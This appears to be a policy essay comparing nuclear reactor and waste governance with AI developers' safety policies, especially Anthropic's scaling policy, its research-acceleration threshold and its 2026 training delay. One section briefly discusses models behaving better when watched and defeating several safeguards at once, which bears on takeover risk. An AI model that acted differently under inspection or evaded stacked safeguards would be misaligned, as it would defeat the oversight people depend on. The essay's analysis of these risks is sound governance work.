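The decay heat falls quickly at first and then slowly. After a full day it can still boil away about 18 tonnes of water an hour, and if nobody replaces the water, the fuel eventually melts. Engineers therefore distinguish between a reactor that has stopped and one in cold shutdown, where the cooling water stays below boiling point at ordinary pressure. Reaching cold shutdown takes pumps, water, electricity and time.

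On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. The three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, so the emergency diesel generators started and powered the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high swept over the site, which stood about 10 metres above the sea. The water flooded nearly all the generators and much of the electrical equipment.

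The fuel in Unit 1 began to melt within hours. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam cooled Unit 3 for about a day and a half and Unit 2 for nearly three days. After the pumps stopped, the fuel in those reactors melted too. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in three of the reactor buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

The Fukushima Daini plant, about 12 kilometres away, shows how much depended on what happened after shutdown. Its four reactors were also running and stopped just as promptly. The tsunami knocked out most of the cooling there as well, but one power line survived. Workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable to bring electricity to the pumps, and all four reactors reached cold shutdown within four days.

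TEPCO, which owned both plants, had calculated in 2008 that waves of more than 15 metres could reach Daiichi. Nothing in the system forced the company to act on this calculation, and by 2011 it had not built defences against such waves. The plant's design basis still assumed a tsunami of about 6 metres. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on research into Japanese nuclear governance before the accident, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance with procedures.

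Regulators and engineers have since put more work into the period after a shutdown. In 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to keep portable equipment that could cool the fuel if the installed systems failed. The reactors at Vogtle store water high in the building, so gravity and natural circulation can cool the fuel for 72 hours without outside power or operator action. These measures have to be in place before an accident because staff at a flooded plant don't have time to devise them.

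### Licensing reactors with nowhere to put the waste

Used fuel needs isolation for far longer than any company lasts, and most experts favour burying it deep in stable rock. The United States began running commercial reactors in the 1950s with nowhere to bury it. In 1979 a federal appeals court told the NRC to consider whether there was reasonable assurance that a solution would be available by the time the reactors' licences expired.

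The NRC answered in 1984 with its "waste confidence decision", which found that a repository would be available by 2007 to 2009 and that the fuel could be stored safely until then. In 1990 it moved the date to the first quarter of the 21st century. In 2010 it dropped the date, finding that a repository would be available "when necessary" and that fuel could be stored safely for at least 60 years after a reactor's licence ended. The agency could rely on these findings whenever it licensed a reactor, instead of re-examining the question each time.

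Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the repository site in 1987, and the Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project. The NRC was therefore expressing confidence in a repository while the government was abandoning the only candidate site.

Several states, a Native American community and environmental groups sued, and in June 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 2010 findings. The court held that the NRC had to examine the environmental effects of never having a repository, since this was now a real possibility. It also found that the agency had not properly examined the risk of leaks and fires in the pools where fuel cools. It did not rule that storage was unsafe. The NRC issued no final licences that depended on the findings until it replaced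 them about two years later.

Its replacement, the Continued Storage rule of 2014, is based on a study of three cases, in which a repository opens within 60 years of the end of a reactor's licence, a century later than that, or never. The same court upheld the new rule in 2016. Licensing no longer depends on a prediction about when disposal will become available, because the NRC has assessed what happens if no repository ever opens.

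The agency has a good argument that waiting is safe. After the fuel has spent some years in a pool, operators can move it to a dry cask, a sealed steel container inside thick concrete or metal. Air cools the cask without pumps or electricity. US plants have used such casks since 1986, and no leak from one has harmed the public. The fuel becomes cooler and less radioactive every year, so it is easier to handle after 50 years than after five.

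The study is weakest in its third case, which assumes that capable institutions will always exist to replace the casks about once a century. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC at the time, objected that the study should have considered what would happen if those institutions didn't last. Dry casks need no emergency crew, but someone must own, guard and eventually replace them.

The United States still has no permanent site for about 95,000 tonnes of used fuel, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). A 1982 law required the federal government to start collecting the fuel by 1998. It never did, and taxpayers have since paid the power companies more than $10 billion in damages. No administration managed to get a state to accept a repository for this fuel and keep the project going through several elections, even though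 the companies' customers had built up a waste fund of more than $40 billion.

### Finland's repository

Finland also started its first reactors without a repository, but it soon drew up a plan with dates. In 1983 the government called for a site to be chosen by 2000 and for disposal to begin in 2020. The companies that own the reactors had to carry out the plan and pay for it, and a later law stopped them from sending spent fuel abroad. The municipality of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear plant on its island of Olkiluoto, could have vetoed the repository but agreed to it, and parliament approved the site in 2001.

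Finland's Onkalo repository for spent nuclear fuel received its operating licence 22 years after work on its tunnels began, AFP reports in eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The project had to pass a series of stage gates. Posiva, the waste company that the reactor owners set up, received its construction licence in 2015 and applied to operate the repository at the end of 2021 (Posiva, 2026). The government wanted the safety regulator's opinion by the end of 2023, but the regulator took until August 2026. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000.

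The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), the licence allows Posiva to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. The canisters will lie in bedrock more than 400 metres down. Burial should continue until the 2120s, when workers will fill the tunnels and the state will take over responsibility.

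No fuel has been buried yet. The regulator must first do a final inspection, and Posiva has not given a detailed schedule for starting. Joule Post expects disposal to begin in the first half of 2027, about seven years later than planned in 1983. Posiva must also update its long-term safety argument within ten years of the licence, so the company still bears the burden of proof after approval.

Finland's task was easier than America's. It has five reactors and about a fifteenth as much fuel to bury, and a town that already had nuclear reactors was willing to host the repository. But Finland also had an affirmative plan, with an end state, a timetable and named companies required to carry it out. The gates determined when each step was safe to take, and when they delayed the project, the next step was still clear.

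### Where the comparison with AI holds

A combined licence fixes the tests for starting a nuclear plant years before anyone knows which ones will be hard to pass. In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI worked out the conditions for resuming its largest training run while the run was already on hold. A developer could instead agree on a list of required results with an outside body before a large run begins. Passing would prove less than it does for a plant, because models are harder to test than pumps, but the company couldn't change the list to suit the results.

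Developers also need a plan for what follows a halt. A reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down, while a model that nobody is running does not, so in that respect a well-contained model is easier to stop. But a model's weights don't decay as nuclear fuel does, so someone has to guard them for as long as they exist. Someone also has to find every copy on other companies' computers, revoke the credentials of any agents that were running, and move hospitals and other critical customers to an older model. Developers can rehearse all of this, as nuclear plants rehearse emergencies.

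AI developers mostly expect that adequate safeguards for much more capable models will exist by the time they need them. The court's 2012 question of what happens if the expected solution never arrives would be a good one to ask them. The NRC could answer that the fuel would stay in its casks and slowly become less dangerous. A developer waiting for a breakthrough in alignment can't give a similar answer, because chips and algorithms improve in the meantime and make superintelligence easier for someone else to build.

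### Where it breaks down

AI has no agreed design basis. A regulator and a power company can agree on which accidents to plan for, such as a break in the largest pipe, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model. Kierans and colleagues are fairly hopeful because researchers have begun to catalogue AI risks, which they think makes it easier to adapt the nuclear industry's safety cases to AI. That seems right for theft of a model's weights, but the list for a misaligned superintelligence would have to include strategies that no human has thought of.

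Nobody knows the laws that govern how AI models fail, either. Engineers can use well-tested laws to calculate the heat in a reactor an hour after shutdown, but no formula predicts how a model's aims will change as it becomes more capable. Risk assessment also assumes that parts fail by accident, but a model, unlike a valve, might work better because an inspector is watching it. A model trying to get past several safeguards could defeat them all at once, as the flood in the example disabled both generators. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail. A developer would have no solid basis for announcing a "takeover frequency" of 1 in 10,000 per year.

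The first nuclear regulators had no such numbers either. For about twenty years, before anyone could calculate the risk, they licensed reactors on the basis of pessimistic assumptions, strong containment and sites away from cities. AI regulators could start in a similar way. But a reactor holds a known amount of radioactive material, so engineers could put an upper limit on the harm long before they could estimate its probability. Collman and colleagues treat this kind of limit as the main difference between ordinary engineering and frontier AI, where developers themselves discuss human extinction. They add that nuclear operators understand their plants so well, and have so many backups, that they can often recover even from several unprecedented failures at once.

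The NRC refused Oklo's application without having to show that the reactor was dangerous. No US agency can do this to an AI model. This is the most obvious gap, and governments could close it. Kierans and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. AI developers that earned a certificate for good safety practice would get a similar cap. They would remain responsible for harm done by outsiders if their own security was poor, as nuclear operators do. This could make companies more careful about accidents they would survive. But as the paper notes, a cap on liability doesn't limit the damage, and no court could collect compensation after a large enough catastrophe.

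Giving a regulator the power to refuse licenses would not make anyone responsible for reaching the end state. The United States had such a regulator, a technology that engineers understood and a legal deadline for collecting the waste, but it still has no repository for it. In Finland, the reactor owners had a legal duty to dispose of their own spent fuel. No company or government has a comparable duty to make superintelligence safe or to ensure that nobody builds it.

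## Anthropic's change from a pause commitment to public goals

An AI developer can rewrite its own safety policy, unlike a power company bound by a reactor licence. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023 and keeps a public log of the changes. This is the fullest record any developer has left of how a gating policy changes under competition.

### A promise the company could revise

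Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund read the first version the same way, as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level.

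In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who worked at Anthropic but was giving his own views, describes a looser promise. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens.

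Both readings fit the text. While a version of the policy was in force, it required Anthropic to stop in certain circumstances, but Anthropic could replace that version. An employee or legislator who relied on the promise and overlooked the escape clause would have expected more than Anthropic had committed to.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards |
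| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible tests and safeguards, first threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Research threshold split in two, new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No protection required against sophisticated insiders at ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold, explicit freedom to pause |
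| 3.2 | April 2026 | Company's trust can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Research threshold revised again, fewer staff see full Risk Reports |

Version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November. The newest item on Anthropic's policy page at that time was a risk report from August (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

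Some early revisions loosened rules that had proved inconvenient. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy allowed six months. The company explained that the shorter deadline made teams test often instead of well. In version 2.1, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. The changes were small and the explanations reasonable, but outsiders also learned that Anthropic might loosen or drop a rule the first time it was hard to follow.

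### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 mainly because one company can't control the total risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the old policy promised to bring the risks of the company's own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it changed the rule before it ever had to pause under it.

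One reason Karnofsky gives for the change is that a pause commitment creates an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Suppose a model's test results are ambiguous. If saying the model crossed the threshold would stop training for a year, and saying it didn't would have no drawback, even honest staff may lean toward saying it didn't. They can answer more freely if a crossed threshold leads only to more monitoring and a public report.

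Anthropic's history fits this argument. In 2025 it applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed them, but the protections were ready, so it could be cautious without stopping anything. By 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a research threshold. But the same incentive is a reason to keep the rule and have someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally judge developers' safety arguments, though no institution yet has the authority to do so.

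Williams and Freund's main reservation is that the new reports still depend on what Anthropic says about itself rather than on an outside party. Zvi Mowshowitz has a more basic objection, to the strategy behind the policy. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate".

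### Plans for one company, advice for all

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should be able to show.

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | What every developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
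| Replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, advise policymakers | The same for well-resourced groups |
| AI systems placed where sabotage could do lasting harm | Report on the systems, the monitoring and the risk | The systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or greatly accelerating research | Security projects, logging, alignment assessments, attacks on its own safeguards, reports | No catastrophe through state-backed thieves, company insiders or the models themselves |

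The recommendations describe results, while the company's plans mostly describe work. This difference matters most in the last row, where Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the best-resourced attackers and controls that even a developer's chief executive couldn't get around. Its own plan is to complete "moonshot" research projects on such security. A company could finish the projects and still have weights that a hostile state could steal. Anthropic expects to lead the industry but says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

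Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

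These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Amodei says a sizable number of developers can build powerful AI, and he wrote in November that the leading American ones were rarely more than a few months apart. Neither promise is likely to apply under those conditions. Anthropic may still pause whenever it chooses, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases.

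The rewritten policy adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If the company goes ahead largely because rivals would create the risk anyway, the report must be approved by the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. This makes it harder for Anthropic to lower its standards unnoticed because a rival is careless.

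An outside review is required when a report covers a highly capable model and its redactions would keep a reasonable safety researcher from judging the conclusions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish criticism, but they can't stop anything. The trust can also ask for a review. It hadn't done so for the August 2026 report, and in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it should at least ask next time. METR later reviewed the section on automated research.

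### The Roadmap as a partial plan

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets dated goals that it grades in public. It may change them, but it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to meet it. This was the position after the update of 19 October 2026:

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of the moonshot security projects | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | "Broadly achieved" |
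| Find more flaws in its safeguards than paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved early |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | None now | Retired in its current form |
| Proposal on evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Log all critical AI development and search the logs with AI | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
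| Framework for the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Raise security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic had also achieved three earlier goals. It had launched the moonshot projects, finished a study of how long to keep user data and published proposals for policymakers.

The second goal is the best example of the format because Anthropic said beforehand what would count as success. It built an automated system to attack the filters that block help with biological weapons, then compared it with outsiders who had tried to win rewards for doing the same. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the people took weeks or months.

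The retired goal is more worrying. Anthropic had been checking samples of its training data against Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should think and behave, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. It had also tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It is now reconsidering which alignment goals are useful. Until it decides, the Roadmap has no dated goal for alignment beyond keeping the public constitution up to date. Anthropic still does a great deal of alignment research, but outsiders have no milestone to hold it to on the problem that matters most for superintelligence.

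Anthropic may not meet its security goals in time. In May, it doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one to two years, and noted that powerful AI might arrive in that time. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had done less work on the physical security those environments would need.

The framework due in January could become the most forward-looking part of the Roadmap. Anthropic says governments may need to limit the speed of AI development directly, because automated research could advance faster than both safety work and law. But it has promised either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one, so it can meet the goal without proposing anything.

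Anthropic organises its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) around five desired outcomes. The first is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", so that developers can build and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm. The second is that all developers follow safe practices and the law enforces them. The others are that democracies keep the lead in AI and use it to promote peace, that AI brings prosperity, and that everyone shares the benefits.

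The first two outcomes together come close to an end state, but Anthropic gives them no order or dates, and the Roadmap's dates stop in July 2027. Achieving every item on the Roadmap would not establish that the technical problems were solved. Anthropic has stated a goal and near-term plans, but it appears not to have worked out the order of the steps between them.

### What counts as doubled progress

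The research threshold is the one most closely connected to superintelligence, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other danger sooner. A developer can reach it in two ways under version 3.4. The first is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

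- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- Automated research could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

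Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Because these gains multiply from year to year, a company progressing at double the rate would achieve a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase in one year, rather than a 2 × 9 = 18-fold increase.

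The example also shows why doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough. If AI speeds up work on algorithms but the supply of chips only triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach 81 (3 × 27 = 81). That is three years of normal progress on algorithms in one year, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3.

Anthropic rewrote this threshold twice in the five months after version 3.0. The original wording could have meant doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April the company chose the first. In July it excluded cases where AI makes a large difference but only offsets a slowdown, leaving the overall rate unchanged, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that speeds up further progress. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

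### Crossing the threshold by forecast

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate slightly below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

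METR also spent 11 weeks studying the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team examined staffing, computing power, and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

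Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Well-defined tasks are also the ones where AI improves most visibly, whereas the policy's threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a real safety concern, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the conclusion.

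Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news page. The filing explains that Anthropic reached this decision by looking at how fast its work is advancing in general and at the future models it expects to build, and not at anything its existing models had done. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the announcement concerned where the company's research is heading.

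Acting on a forecast is sensible here because test scores, like OpenAI's measure of research speed, are a lagging indicator. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier amendment that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A threshold that counts as met once a company expects to reach it gives earlier warning, as a safety margin does. But Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

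The announcement made the plans in the last row of the policy's table apply, including the logging system, the security projects and the alignment assessments, but it didn't trigger a pause. The logging system wasn't due for another seven weeks, and the company-wide security improvements not until July. Anthropic had thought AI might automate or dramatically accelerate its research as soon as early 2027, and had expected to achieve most of its goals by then. Version 2.2 would have required specified safeguards before Anthropic could continue training or deploying a model that crossed a similar threshold.

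It isn't clear whether the rule on outside reviews now applies. The policy requires an outside review for a "highly capable" model, but Anthropic has declared the threshold met without saying that any particular model crossed it. In its filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

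*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better ones.

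None of Anthropic's promises to delay appears to have required this pause. The company stopped because its leaders judged its safeguards inadequate. The old policy would have required them to stop for that reason, but they chose the standard themselves and will decide when they have met it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished training one generation of models and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another reader replied that the staff transfers would be an expensive way to fake a pause, and a third expected that employees would expose a fake one.

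Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues while the training run is on hold, so most of the lost time is recovered. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

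These estimates measure only time. Six weeks of work on security could prevent the theft of a model even if the model arrives on almost the same date. The value of the delay therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic fixes by January, which the company hasn't yet reported.

### Amodei's proposals for pacing

In September, Amodei had proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. When the company filed to go public in October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it would take the other two steps only if the whole industry did. The November delay suggests that this conclusion was slightly too pessimistic.

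Amodei's second essay outlines a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency can lengthen the wait.
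5. Models that reach certain capability thresholds can't be trained or deployed without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it, under a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. This would add an outside decision maker, which Anthropic's own policy lacks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

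Unlike the gates in company policies, the waiting period ends after a set time whatever the evidence shows. If a company finished training a model on 1 March, a 90-day rule would keep it from using the model to build a successor until 30 May. Meanwhile, it could use the model to look for security flaws or study diseases. Regulators would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, but they wouldn't have to prove that any of them is dangerous. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

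The AI Futures Project supports the first three elements but disagrees with Amodei on several other points. It would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on research than make training depend on thresholds and safety improvements, since nobody can yet assess those improvements reliably. It also thinks making the risk very small will take many years. In Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a US-only slowdown would use up that lead long before the work was done. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with China. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

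His proposals would slow progress toward superintelligence without describing the endpoint. For instance, they include no test for when the waiting periods could lapse or when superintelligence would be safe to build. A law without such a test can still be worth passing, but it would not fill the central gap in Anthropic's Roadmap.

### What one company's record can't settle

Anthropic credits its earlier policy with getting its ASL-3 protections built, because a firm requirement made departments cooperate on work that might otherwise have waited. With the Roadmap, Anthropic is trying to keep this pressure without the threat of a pause. In the Roadmap's first eight months, Anthropic reported achieving five goals, one early and another after a postponement, and retired a sixth. This is progress, but missing a goal doesn't delay a product, whereas failing to meet the old requirement could.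 A company can also act well without a rule, as the November delay shows, but outsiders then can't predict whether it will do so again.

Anthropic withdrew its original promise to pause before it had to keep it with a rival close behind, so it is unknown whether it would have done so. It is also unclear from its record how much a long pause would have cost. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have expected so short a delay to make little difference. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that any unilateral caution ruins a company.

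The case against stopping alone depends on what rivals would do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates it with a company that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it develops the most advanced AI itself, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. By the company's estimates, stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. But the competitor may think the same about itself, in which case both continue, each believing that it is making the world safer. The company is also assuming that the competitor wouldn't slow down in response. Anthropic can't test that assumption with a six-week delay during which its research continues.
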